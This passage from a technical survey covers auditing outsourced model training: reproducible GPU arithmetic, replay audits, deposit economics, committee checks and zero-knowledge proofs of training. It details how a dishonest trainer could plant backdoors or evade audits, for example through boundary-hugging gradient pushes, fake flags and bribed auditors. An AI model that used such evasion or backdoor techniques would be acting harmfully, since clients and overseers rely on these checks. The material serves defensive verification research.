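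A dishonest trainer could also falsify the records. If it knows which GPU the auditor uses, it can work out which results fall near a boundary there and choose the direction it prefers. With $n$ such results, it can choose among $2^n$ models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that $n$ is small, but 25 choices per step add up to about two million over the ResNet-50 run, which allows an enormous number of models. Their better argument is that each choice changes one number by the smallest possible amount, and that differences between GPUs altered the finished model less than reordering the data did. However, their experiment measured accidental differences, and a dishonest trainer would choose deliberately. At the least, the auditor should follow the record only where its own result is close to a boundary. Otherwise the trainer could slightly change any number it liked.

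### Fixing the order of every sum

Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that the differences stay within the extra digits. Their software library, RepOps, prevents the differences. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU calculate many entries at once but adds the terms of each sum in a fixed order. This wastes some of the GPU's capacity, especially on small matrices, which have fewer entries to calculate at once.

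The version that Arun and colleagues tested worked on only one GPU at a time and only with 32-bit numbers, but most large models are trained on many GPUs with numbers of fewer bits. Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, removed both limits for OPEN-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter language model that they trained from scratch on 48 GPUs.

Training on a cluster adds two more ways for results to differ. The order of the data usually depends on the number of GPUs, so the team defined a single stream of text that depends only on the seed and the dataset. The order in which the GPUs' gradients are added can also vary, so the team fixed that too. A single machine can then do the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn and get the same weights.

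Most of the matrix multiplications in OPEN-1B use 8-bit integers, which the team chose because they made training about 1.8 times faster. Integer addition is exact, so its order doesn't matter, but the run's reproducibility doesn't depend on this. The optimizer and several other parts still use floating point, and a version with 16-bit floating point throughout was also reproducible.

| Method | Training task | GPUs | Slowdown for the trainer |
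|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding records | ResNet-50 (23M parameters), full training; GPT-2 (117M), fine-tuning | A40, Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| RepOps | DistilBERT (66M), training | T4 | 3.6 times |
| RepOps | DistilBERT (66M), training | A100 | 4.1 times |
| RepOps | Llama (1B), training | T4 | 4.7 times |
| RepOps | Llama (1B), training | A100 | 1.7 times |
| RepOps | Llama (8B), LoRA fine-tuning | A100 | 2.3 times |
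| OPEN-1B | 1.61B, training from scratch | 48 H100s | 5.2 times, or 6.7 with hashing |

The client of a refereed job pays for at least two trainers, so training the one-billion-parameter Llama on A100s would take about 3.3 times as much computation as a single ordinary run.

### What OPEN-1B gave up

The last figure in the table includes hashing the batches, weights, optimizer values and gradients after every step. Hashing took about six seconds of a typical 28-second step. Most of that time was spent moving data off the GPUs, so Donaghy and colleagues expect to nearly eliminate it by hashing on the GPUs. The rest of the slowdown may be harder to remove. On a single machine with eight GPUs, ordinary software was 6.8 times as fast as theirs, even when theirs did no hashing. The gap was smaller on six machines, partly because a slow network slowed the ordinary software.

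Training OPEN-1B took 27.8 days and covered 400 billion tokens. At the speed the team measured for ordinary software, the same GPUs could have processed about 2.7 trillion in that time. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. It averages 31.9 on a set of standard benchmarks, against 25.4 for OPEN-1B. Fewer tokens probably explain much of the gap, but training with integers also did some harm, since OPEN-1B's training loss ended about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit model the team trained with ordinary software on the same data.

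### Reproducing a GPU's arithmetic on a CPU

*Hawkeye*, by Badash, Boneh, Komargodski and Srivastava, does not slow the trainer. It leaves the GPU's matrix multiplication unchanged, and an auditor who knows which type of GPU the trainer used can simulate it on an ordinary processor (CPU).

NVIDIA doesn't publish every detail of how its chips add, so the team worked it out by giving a chip huge numbers that cancel each other, along with tiny numbers. A tiny number disappears if the chip adds it while the huge ones are still in the sum, and survives if the huge ones have already cancelled. The team tried different groups of numbers and found that NVIDIA's Ampere chips add the running total and eight products first, then eight more. The newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once and keep one more binary digit. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

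*Hawkeye*'s imitation of the GPU matched it bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. But multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, compared with well under a millisecond on an H100 at full speed. At that rate, one training step on 2,048 tokens with a seven-billion-parameter model would take nearly nine hours, based on the common estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter and token. *Hawkeye* also covers only matrix products. Nobody has yet combined these products into a complete model, and attention, a central part of language models, needs further work.

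For these reasons, *Hawkeye* would suit a referee better than it would a second trainer. A referee without a GPU could use it to recompute the one matrix product that two trainers dispute. To avoid false disputes, the trainers would still need the same type of GPU, and software that always divides the work in the same way.

### When every party is dishonest

If A and B agree to submit the same backdoored model, their hashes match and no dispute begins. The client accepts the model with more confidence than if it had hired only one of them.

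The referee can also accept a wrong model when dishonest trainers don't coordinate. Suppose A skips step 3 and B skips step 6. They first disagree at step 3, where B is right, so the referee rejects A and accepts B's model, which is also wrong. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that among $k$ dishonest trainers, the referee exposes $k - 1$ and accepts the last.

Hiring more providers helps only if they are independent. Arun and colleagues warn that if two trainers use the same third-party data centre, one intruder could alter both runs in the same way.

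### When nobody challenges

Verde has several trainers run every job, so there is always another result to compare a false one with. Srivastava and colleagues' scheme is *optimistic*, which means the client accepts the model unless someone objects. One trainer does the job, and a client who becomes suspicious asks an auditor, perhaps a non-profit organisation or a competing provider, to repeat it. This saves the second run in most cases. But a client will rarely suspect a well-hidden backdoor, so the employee who planted one would probably never face an audit. Clients could order audits at random, but somebody would have to pay for the full runs, and most would find nothing.

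The search protects honest trainers from false accusations. An auditor who claims to have found cheating has to name the step where it happened, and a judge can check the claim by rerunning only that step.

### When the trainer withholds something

A trainer who is about to lose a dispute might stop answering. Srivastava and colleagues treat a missed deadline as a failed audit. This seems to be the only workable rule, but the judge needs some way to tell a refusal from a lost message.

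The problem is worse if the trainer withholds what the auditor needs to begin. An auditor cannot repeat a run without the data, the random seed and the starting weights, and the rounding method also requires the records. A client who supplied the data and chose an open base model can give most of this to an auditor directly. If the model is proprietary, only auditors whom the trainer trusts with the weights can take part. The guarantee still requires only one honest auditor, but that auditor must be among those the trainer has chosen.

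### A run that anyone can check

Donaghy and colleagues removed that choice by publishing the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary PC or a Mac and compare the result with the published hash. The auditor needs neither the trainer's permission nor a similar cluster, and one honest person who checks a false step is enough to expose it.

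An auditor can even check steps that look like cheating. The OPEN-1B recipe skips five updates whenever the gradient is unusually large, which happened twice. Since the rule is public and the gradients are reproducible, anyone can confirm that the ten skipped updates were legitimate.

Checking the whole run would take many volunteers. At the team's measured speed, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and nearly two and a half years for all 80,957. A volunteer who wants to check step 150 needs the state after step 149, and the nearest published checkpoint is at step 100. They can replay the 49 steps in between, or get the state from another volunteer and check it against the published hash.

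If volunteers pick steps at random, many will check the same ones. After $M$ checks of a run with $N$ steps, the chance that nobody has checked a particular step is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^M \approx e^{-M/N}$$

To bring this down to 5 percent, $M$ has to be about three times $N$, or roughly 243,000 checks. Assigning steps to volunteers would take far fewer checks, but a volunteer might report a pass without running anything. Each step should therefore go to several people who don't know each other.

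A complete set of checks would show that the published data and recipe produced the published model, but not that the data is harmless. The mix contains 332 million documents, mostly web pages, and somebody could have planted a backdoor in a few of them before the team collected them. Auditors also depend on RepOps, a library written by Gensyn. If it contained an error or a hidden instruction, every replay that used it would reproduce the fault and match the published hash. Auditors could check for such faults with a second library, written independently to the same rules of arithmetic.

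Few commercial clients could publish this much, so most would still have to choose a few auditors and trust at least one of them.

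## Deposits and penalties for trainers who cheat for profit

A client who cannot pay for a second full training run may still get honest work from a provider that cheats only for money. Cheating has to be less profitable than honest training, and a partial audit can ensure this if failing it costs the provider enough money.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2019) designed *VeriML*, a training service for such a provider, which they call "malicious but rational". They mainly wanted to prevent overcharging. Nobody knows in advance how many steps a model will need, so a server could run 1,000 steps and charge for 10,000. In their design, the server commits to every state, the client picks a few steps at random, and the server gives a short cryptographic proof that it computed each one correctly. If the server ran only 70,000 of the 100,000 steps on the bill, 14 proofs expose it more than 99 percent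 of the time. Zhao, Shen and colleagues consider 10 to 15 proofs enough in practice, because a server must skip many steps to save a worthwhile amount. For a small linear regression model, the proofs took the server about 2.2 percent of the training time.

A server that fails this check loses only its fee. Zhao, Shen and colleagues considered adding deposits, held by a program on a blockchain (a public record that many computers keep jointly). But if the client reports that a proof failed, the program cannot easily determine whether the server cheated or the client is lying. They left this problem open.

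### When honesty pays

Let $R$ be the fee, $L$ the deposit that a caught cheat forfeits, $C$ the cost of honest training and $C'$ the cost of the dishonest version. The auditor catches the cheat with probability $p$. If nobody catches it, the cheat also collects an outside gain $V$, such as a payment from someone who wants a backdoor in the model. Honest training earns $R - C$, so it pays better when

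$$R - C > (1-p)(R+V) - pL - C'$$

which rearranges to

$$p(R+L) > (C - C') + (1-p)V$$

The left side is the expected penalty, since a provider who is caught loses both the fee and the deposit. The right side is the saved cost plus the expected outside gain. *SEDULity*, a 2025 scheme for paid training, adds the condition that an honest trainer must make a profit, because otherwise nobody would take the job.

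The condition is easy to meet when cheating brings no outside gain. Suppose a provider skips a share $f$ of the training steps and the auditor replays one step at random. The provider saves $fC$, and the auditor catches it with probability $f$. The condition becomes $f(R+L) > fC$, which simplifies to $R+L > C$. Any fee $R$ above the training cost $C$ is therefore enough, even without a deposit $L$.

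An outside gain changes this. In an example with invented figures, a client pays $1,000 for a 200-step job that costs $800 to run, the provider deposits $2,000, and the auditor replays ten random steps.

- The provider skips 20 steps. It saves $80, and the auditor catches it 66 percent of the time, so the expected penalty is 0.66 × $3,000 = $1,980. Skipping is a bad idea.
- The provider plants a backdoor in one step, for which somebody will pay $100,000. It saves nothing, but the auditor catches it only 5 percent of the time. The expected penalty is $150 and the expected gain is $95,000.

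To deter the backdoor, the client would have to require a deposit of about $1.9 million on a $1,000 job. If the deposit stayed at its original level, the auditor would have to replay 195 of the 200 steps. The client also has to guess $V$, because only the cheating trainer knows it.

### A committee that replays intervals

In *OVIG*, a committee decides whether the provider cheated. Before training starts, the model's owner publishes the base model, the data, the settings, the random seed and the batch order, putting only hashes of the large files on the blockchain. The provider then trains the model, saves the training state every 2,000 steps, say, and commits to the saved states and the final model.

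Each saved state ends one interval and begins the next. The first must match the base model and the last must match the delivered one, so the provider cannot submit intervals from a different run, as it could in *SciCheck*. Every committee member then replays the same randomly selected intervals. If a majority accepts all of them, the provider receives its fee and gets its deposit back. If any interval fails, the provider loses the fee and some or all of the deposit.

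The members may use different GPUs from the provider's, so they cannot require bit-identical results. Each member replays an interval to get its own final weights. It then computes the gradient on one agreed batch twice, once at these weights and once at the weights the provider recorded, and subtracts one from the other. This gives one difference for each trainable weight. The member computes about two dozen percentiles of these differences, such as the median and the maximum. Each percentile must lie below a published boundary, for both absolute and relative differences.

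To set the boundary, somebody trains honestly for a short stretch, replays the training on different GPUs, records the largest difference for each weight and takes the same percentiles. The team used ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and tripled the boundary as a safety margin. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, had already used measured percentiles to check model inference. For language models, their limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than limits derived from worst-case rounding.

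Percentiles reveal concentrated changes that a single distance would hide. If honest replays differ by 1 in each of 1,000 entries, the Euclidean distance between them is $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. A trainer who cheats by changing only one entry, by 31, stays within that distance, but the maximum difference is 31 times the honest one. To save time, the team checked a random 200,000 of 24.9 million entries, which weakened this advantage somewhat. A sample of that size would miss a difference confined to 50 entries about two times in three.

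### Why gradients, and what they miss

The reason to compare gradients rather than weights is that some weights matter much more than others. Take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and a loss of $50a^2 + 0.005b^2$. Its gradient is $(100a,\ 0.01b)$. Moving $a$ by 0.01 changes the gradient by 1, while moving $b$ by the same amount changes it by 0.0001. A test of the distance between weights gives the same result for both moves. Training software also often clips or scales down updates, which shrinks the change that cheating makes to the weights.

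The same property makes some changes hard to detect. A change that hardly affects the loss near the declared data hardly affects the gradient either. A well-made backdoor could be such a change, because it acts only on a trigger absent from the declared data. Gradients therefore seem a good way to detect skipped work, but may be less suited to detecting sabotage.

### Five attacks and one that knows the test

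The team tried five classes of attack. They ran the first four on a language model with four billion parameters (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier (BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion). They ran the fifth on all of these except the image generator.

| Attack | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Dropped data | Uses nine of the ten parts of a batch |
| Stale update | Reuses a gradient from an earlier step |
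| Lower precision | Computes with 16-bit numbers and declares 32-bit |
| Altered input | Changes one token of a text, or a tenth of an image |
| Targeted push | Adds a gradient that favours a chosen wrong answer |

For each of the first four, the provider tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals. The test rejected all 200 and none of the others. With one-step intervals, the differences were typically between 700 and 2.4 million times the boundary. But the zero success rate applies only to intervals the committee replays, and a 5 percent sample will usually miss a single tampered interval.

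The fifth attacker knows the boundary and stays inside it. At each step it computes the honest gradient and a second one that pushes the model towards the wrong answer, then adds as much of the second as the test will accept. The team picked 100 cases per model in which the right answer narrowly beat the runner-up, and had the attacker promote the runner-up for 100 steps. The attack changed 86 of Qwen's answers and all 100 from each of the two classifiers when there was no test, but none when it had to stay inside the boundary.

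A limit on the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, did much worse than the gradient test. With one-step intervals, it stopped the attack on Qwen but let 60 percent of the attacks on ResNet succeed. With 2,000-step intervals, every attack on Qwen succeeded as well, while the gradient test still stopped them all.

This partly answers Xia and colleagues' objection that small permitted shifts can add up. In the median Qwen case, 100 steps of pushing closed about 0.0014 percent of the gap between the two answers. Even if the pushes added up evenly, a million steps would close only about 14 percent of it. However, the attacker only varied the strength of one obvious push and did not search for changes that the gradient test can barely detect, which a serious saboteur would try first.

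### False rejections, overhead and deposits

The original boundary wrongly rejected at most 0.433 percent of honest steps. After the team tripled it, the boundary wrongly rejected at most 0.1 percent of honest intervals in most tests. The highest rate was 1.1 percent, when the team measured the boundary on mathematics problems and applied it to training on general instructions.

These errors accumulate over an audit. With an error rate of one in a thousand per interval, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 intervals about 2.5 percent of the time. At 1.1 percent per interval, it would fail about 24 percent of the time. In its payoff calculation, the team assumes a 0.5 percent chance that an honest provider fails over the whole job and calls this conservative. That figure looks optimistic unless the majority vote filters out many of the errors.

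The overhead estimates are for a million-step run that trains 24.9 million of Qwen's weights. When a committee of five audits 5 percent of the run's 2,000-step intervals, the system adds 14.3 percent to the computation. Each member replays 5 percent of the run, for a total equal to a quarter of its steps, so the 14.3 percent figure seems to depend on a replayed step taking little more than half as long as a training step.

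Saving the state after every step would take 90.60 TiB (about 100 terabytes) of storage, while saving it every 2,000 steps would take only 46.48 GiB. Training all four billion weights would require about 160 times as much storage in either case.

For this job, the team calculates a deposit of $493. At every audit rate they list, the deposit equals about $24 divided by the audited share, plus the committee's costs. Renting a GPU for the whole run costs roughly $24, so these deposits appear to be large enough to deter a provider that would save the entire cost of training but gain nothing else by cheating.

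The team's general formula does allow for one. It also includes the probability $\eta$ that an honest provider fails the audit:

$$(p - \eta)(R+L) > (C - C') + (1-p)V$$

If a backdoor in one interval were worth $10,000, with $p = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.005$, the deposit would have to be about $211,000. An honest provider would lose over $1,000 on average to false rejections, on a job that costs about $24 to run. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) describes the same problem for services that run models. Taking the whole deposit made strategic cheating unprofitable, but every false alarm also took all of an honest operator's stake.

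OVIG states that its guarantee does not cover deviations that are invisible in the gradients, a committee with a dishonest majority, or attacks on the optimizer's state. The last exclusion matters for optimizers such as Adam, which keep running averages. If a provider tampers with the averages saved at the end of one interval, the updates in the next interval change, and a replay of that interval starts from the tampered values.

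### Auditors who approve without checking

Penalties work only if somebody does the replays. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, analyse the *verifier's dilemma*, which arises when auditors, like the trainer, care only about money. If the penalties deter all cheating, every honest check ends in a pass, so an auditor can report a pass without checking and save the cost of the replay. Once the auditors stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again.

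Zhao, Chen and colleagues prove that if auditors report only "pass" or "fail", and checking costs anything, no payment scheme can make honesty the best choice for the trainer and the auditors at the same time. A reward for catching cheats doesn't solve the problem, because auditors earn it less often as cheating becomes rarer. If a check costs $10 and the reward is $1,000, checking is profitable only while more than 1 percent of trainers cheat in a way the check would catch.

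OVIG has this weakness. Its committee members vote only to accept or reject, and its designers assume both that participants maximize their payoff and that most committee members check honestly. By the theorem, those two assumptions conflict unless something else makes checking worthwhile.

### Flags for the auditors to find

Zhao, Chen and colleagues give auditors something to find even when the trainer is honest. Each stage of the training run has three possible random seeds, one normal and two alternatives. The trainer secretly picks a fifth of the stages as flags, trains each with one of the alternative seeds, and commits to the list. Flagged stages are still genuine training, so they don't harm the model.

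An auditor replays a stage with the normal seed. If the result does not match, the auditor tries one of the two alternative seeds, and if that fails too, reports the other. The scheme uses two kinds of flag so that an auditor cannot stop at the first mismatch and report "flag". Five auditors check the same stages and commit to their reports before anyone reveals them, so they cannot copy each other's answers. An auditor earns a reward for each flag the majority confirms and pays a fine of twice that amount for each report the majority contradicts.

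In another invented example, replaying a stage costs $1, the reward is $12 and the fine is $24. An honest auditor spends an average of $1.20 per stage, because flagged stages need a second replay, and earns $2.40 in rewards. An auditor who always reports "normal" without checking loses $4.80 per stage. One who always reports the same kind of flag is right a tenth of the time and loses $20.40 per stage.

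The researchers tested the scheme on small image classifiers, with 1,000 stages of one epoch each. Checking 50 stages took each auditor 6.1 percent of the training time, so five auditors used about 30 percent in total. Each auditor was sent 14 to 18 percent as much data as training generated. The client would pay for more than the computing, because for this share of flags Zhao, Chen and colleagues specify a reward of at least 11 times the cost of a replay. At that rate, five auditors would earn about 55 percent of what the training costs.

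In the tests of partial cheating, the trainer ran some stages honestly and faked the others. The fee was twice the cost of training, and a trainer who was caught lost only the fee.

- With 50 stages checked, the auditors caught almost every partial fake.
- With ten or more, a cheating trainer lost money unless it ran at least 90 percent of the stages honestly.
- With one, honest training still earned the most, as the calculation with a single replay predicts.

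A trainer can improve its odds by declaring a fake stage to be a flag. When an auditor replays that stage, neither the normal seed nor the chosen alternative matches, so the auditor reports one of the two kinds of flag more or less at random. The trainer's claim then gets a majority half the time. If the fee is twice the cost, this trainer is exactly as well off as an honest one when one stage is checked, and worse off when two are checked.

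The disguise matters more for a backdoor. If the trainer plants it in one of 1,000 stages and the auditors check 50, they catch it only 2.5 percent of the time, and the penalty would have to be about 39 times the outside gain to deter this. Zhao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer might profit from corrupting the model and leave detailed study of this to future work.

### Trainers and auditors who collude

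A trainer can also bribe auditors to confirm its false flags. If three of five auditors must agree, each bribed auditor reduces the number of lucky guesses the trainer needs from the others.

| Auditors working with the trainer | Chance of catching a fake stage that they check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 5/16 |
| 2 | 1/8 |
| 3 or more | 0 |

The client has to order checks of 60 percent more stages to make up for one bribed auditor, and four times as many to make up for two. If three are bribed, no number of checks is enough.

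The trainer could instead sell its list of flags. All five auditors could then collect their rewards without replaying anything, and the trainer could cheat wherever it liked. Zhao, Chen and colleagues' proof that auditors will do their work covers collusion among auditors, but it assumes the trainer does not collude with them. Auditors could also split the cost of one replay and all report its result, so the client would pay for five checks and get one.

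Fines for disagreement do not prevent collusion. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) examines a client who gives the same job to two cloud servers and fines the cheat if their answers differ. Two servers that agree on a wrong answer avoid the fine, and they can sign their own contract that penalizes whichever one breaks the agreement. The paper's remedy is another contract, which rewards a server for reporting the collusion.

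Drawing the auditors at random from a larger pool, as *VeriLLM* (2025) does for services that run models, makes it harder to arrange a deal in advance. If a fifth of a large pool is corrupt, a committee of five has a corrupt majority about 5.8 percent of the time, and a committee of eleven about 1.2 percent. However, each extra member requires another set of replays, and a random draw gives little protection if the trainer can identify the members and bribe them before they vote.

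## Zero-knowledge proofs against a malicious trainer and a curious auditor

Auditors who replay training have to see the checkpoints and the data, and the client has to trust them to report what they find. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a diagnostic model on patient records, and a regulator wants evidence that it followed the approved procedure. The company is the malicious trainer, which might lie about the training. The regulator is the honest but curious auditor, whose staff would run the checks properly but might also copy the weights or look up a patient if they could.

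A zero-knowledge proof of training can protect against both a malicious trainer and a curious auditor. The company publishes commitments to its data and its finished model, along with a file showing that the declared algorithm produces the model from the data. The regulator can check the file without seeing the data or the weights. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formally defines what such a proof must guarantee.

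A zero-knowledge proof hides private information only from the auditor. The trainer can still read the data, so a hospital that distrusts the cloud provider training its model also needs an enclave or multiparty computation.

### One training step as equations

Take a model with one frozen weight, $w = 2$, and a LoRA adapter made of two trainable numbers, $a = 1$ and $b = 1$. It predicts $y = (w + ba)x$. The next training example has input $x = 2$ and correct answer $t = 4$, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. With half the squared error as the loss, the whole step consists of these equations:

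$$y = (w + ba)x = 6, \qquad e = y - t = 2$$

$$g_a = e\,b\,x = 4, \qquad g_b = e\,a\,x = 4$$

$$a' = a - \eta g_a = 0.6, \qquad b' = b - \eta g_b = 0.6$$

The first line is the forward pass, the second gives the gradients and the third is the update. The trainer does four things to turn the step into a proof.

1. It commits to the base model, the starting adapter and the dataset, and publishes the settings.
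2. It writes the step as equations like these, with whole numbers in place of decimals. At a scale of 1,000, for example, 0.6 becomes 600.
3. It proves that the committed numbers satisfy every equation.
4. It uses the commitment to $a'$ and $b'$ as the starting point of the next step.

Each way of cheating breaks a particular equation or link.

| Cheat | Where the proof fails |
|---|---|
| Skips the update and keeps $a = 1$ | The update equation requires 0.6 |
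| Skips a whole step | No proof connects the state before it to the state after it |
| Fabricates $a' = 0.3$ | The update equation would need a gradient of 7, but the gradient equation gives 4 |
| Uses a learning rate of 0.01 | The update equation contains the published 0.1 |
| Trains on an undeclared example | The example has no path to the root of the dataset's Merkle tree |
| Starts from another base model | The commitment to $w$ does not match the published one |

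The auditor must also count the links, because a trainer who stops after nine of ten steps still has nine valid links. Akgül and colleagues therefore put the step number into each link. Their equations also cover the AdamW optimizer, so the trainer has to prove how the optimizer's running averages changed. If the old average is 2, the gradient is 4, and the new average is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the gradient, the result must be 2.2. When the researchers tampered with the learning rate and with one of the averaging constants, the proofs failed immediately.

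### Checking a sum without seeing its terms

A real training step contains billions of multiplications, mostly in matrix products, and the auditor must check them without seeing the numbers. The main tool is the *sumcheck protocol*, which tests a long sum at one random point. Suppose the trainer has committed to two secret lists, (3, 5) and (2, 4), and claims that 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26.

The trainer draws a straight line through each list, so that $X = 0$ gives the first entry and $X = 1$ the second:

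$$A(X) = 3 + 2X, \qquad B(X) = 2 + 2X$$

The trainer multiplies the lines and sends the auditor the product, $g(X) = 6 + 10X + 4X^2$. The auditor checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26$. It then picks a random number, say 7, and asks the trainer to open both commitments at that point. The trainer shows that $A(7) = 17$ and $B(7) = 16$, and their product is 272, which matches $g(7)$.

A trainer who claims 27 has to send a different polynomial, such as $6 + 11X + 4X^2$. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 27, but its value at 7 is 279, and the auditor rejects the claim. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and real systems pick the point from about $2^{255}$ numbers, so a false claim almost never passes. A longer list needs one round for each halving of its length, so 4,096 entries take 12 rounds.

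The trainer must not know the random point before it sends $g$, or it could design a false polynomial that gives the right value there. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for LoRA fine-tuning in which the trainer computes each random point by hashing all the commitments so far. This makes the proof an ordinary file that anyone can check later. It also prevents the auditor from sending dishonest challenges.

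Some parts of a language model, such as softmax, use exponentials, which additions and multiplications cannot express directly. For these, the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. The auditor must build this table, because a trainer who built it could substitute a different function.

A trainer's false proof has a small chance of being accepted at each step, and these chances add up over a training run. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, estimate that a run with millions of steps loses about 25 bits of security. A system that starts with 128 bits would keep about 103, which is ample.

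### What a curious auditor could learn

In the toy example, the auditor learns from $g(0) = 6$ that the first entries multiply to 6. Real systems therefore add random masks to the polynomials.

The commitments can also leak the weights. *zkLLMPoT* commits to each row of a weight matrix separately and adds a random value to each commitment, which acts like a salt. Without this value, the auditor could recover a row of four weights with 16 possible values each by trying all 65,536 combinations.

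Opening a commitment at a random point can also leak the committed matrix, because in the simplest method the trainer sends the auditor a weighted sum of the rows. If one opening reveals row 1 plus twice row 2, and another reveals row 1 plus three times row 2, subtracting the first from the second gives row 2. After as many independent openings as there are rows, the auditor could work out the whole matrix. zkLLMPoT has the trainer prove facts about the weighted sum without sending it.

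With these precautions, the commitments hide the weights even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. They bind the trainer only as long as a mathematical problem called the discrete logarithm remains hard. If somebody later solved that problem, trainers could forge new proofs, but the old commitments would still hide the weights.

A zero-knowledge proof still reveals the answer to the auditor's question. The auditor in zkLLMPoT chooses texts and learns the model's loss on them, and an unusually low loss suggests that the model saw the text in training. A curious auditor could submit a sentence about a named patient and use the loss to guess whether it was in the training data. The zero-knowledge guarantee allows this because the loss is part of the public claim, so the trainer has to limit which texts the auditor may submit and how many. ZKAudit, built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues,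 also reveals the model's architecture.

### From a thousand weights to ten million

Garg and colleagues proved that logistic regression models, which have no hidden layers, were trained correctly. Sun, Bai and colleagues did this for neural networks in *zkDL*, taking less than a second to prove each update for a network with ten million weights and batches of 64 examples. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, in which the trainer does not have to fix the number of steps in advance. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, neither zkDL nor Kaizen implemented softmax, which classifiers normally use, so they added it in ZKAudit.

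These systems can prove updates to the model's own weights. The figures for the first two rows come from the comparison in *zkLLMPoT*.

| System | Model | Weights | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 s, after 3,690 s for commitments | 350 MB | 30 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 s per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
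| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 s per image | 9 kB | 0.01 s |

At 882 seconds per step, proving a run of 1,000 steps with Kaizen would take about ten days.

### Adapters for language models

The systems for language models prove only adapter training. This saves some work because the trainer computes no weight gradients for the frozen base model, but it still has to prove the forward pass through every layer and propagate gradients back through them. In Liao and colleagues' measurements, the update equations accounted for at most 0.2 seconds of a proof that took two to four minutes.

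| System | Base model | Adapters | Batch | Proving time per step | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion weights | On one matrix per layer | 1 text | 122 s | 1.87 s per step |
| VeriLoRA | OPT, 13 billion weights | On one matrix per layer | 1 text | 249 s | 3.73 s per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | Not named | Rank 8 | 64 texts | 16.8 s | 0.18 s for the run |
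| Akgül and colleagues | Not named | Rank 16 | 64 texts | 31.2 s | 0.18 s for the run |

VeriLoRA's paper does not report the rank it used, which sets the size of the adapter. For a model of LLaMA-2-7B's size, adapters like these would contain about 2.1 million trainable numbers at rank 8, or 0.03 percent of the total. The paper also gives no separate proof size, but the commitments alone took up 136 to 233 megabytes. Creating them took another 156 to 554 seconds, though the trainer could presumably reuse the part that covers the frozen weights.

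Liao and colleagues describe their proofs as about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training, but for the three-billion-weight model they report 122 seconds per sample for proving and 0.89 for training, a factor of 137. At that speed, a client would wait about 14 months for proofs of three epochs over 100,000 samples on one GPU, compared with three days for the training alone. The trainer could probably spread the proofs over many GPUs after training.

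Verification in VeriLoRA also takes longer than the training step, at 1.87 seconds against 0.89. An auditor with a suitable GPU and permission to see everything would finish sooner by repeating the run, so for now the proof's main benefit is secrecy. Larger batches should shift this comparison in favour of the proof, because verification time grows slowly with the amount of computation.

Akgül and colleagues avoid this problem by folding their proofs together in pairs. Each new proof shows that two neighbouring proofs are valid and that the first ends where the second begins. Fourteen rounds of this reduced 10,000 step proofs to one and took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. Each step proof was about 220 kilobytes, and the final proof for the whole run was 4.1 megabytes.

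Their proving times are harder to interpret. The paper never gives the base model's name or size, yet it reports proving a step on 64 texts in a seventh of the time VeriLoRA needed for one text. Doubling the rank also nearly doubled the proving time. In a complete proof, the frozen layers should account for most of the work, so the rank should have little effect on the proving time, as in VeriLoRA. The base model may have been very small, or the proof may cover less of the computation than the paper's description suggests. Until somebody reproduces the result on a named model, VeriLoRA's longer proving times are the better guide.

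Governance analysts have called zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical for the largest training runs, a judgement that Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute.

### Soundness covers only the written claim

A sound proof establishes only the claim it states, so a small omission from that claim can matter a great deal. In VeriLoRA, the trainer is supposed to draw each batch from the training dataset, but the proof does not show that it did. A trainer could use other examples, compute the gradients and updates correctly, and still pass. Akgül and colleagues prevent this with a proof that every example belongs to the committed dataset.

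*zkLLMPoT* proves the loss of a committed model but not how the model was trained. The auditor picks the evaluation texts after the trainer commits to the model, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them.

Proving time does not depend on how long the training lasted. For a text of 512 tokens, the estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes. These times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data, so a complete proof for a real model might take longer.

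Testing a model's loss can expose a provider that returns the base model unchanged. In published results that zkLLMPoT cites, fine-tuning on biomedical text lowered the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who required a loss below 1.1 would reject that base model and accept the fine-tuned one. If one epoch were enough to reach 1.05, a provider that ran one epoch and billed for three would also pass. The employee's backdoored model would pass too, because the auditor's texts would almost certainly not contain the trigger.

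### Harmful data with a valid proof

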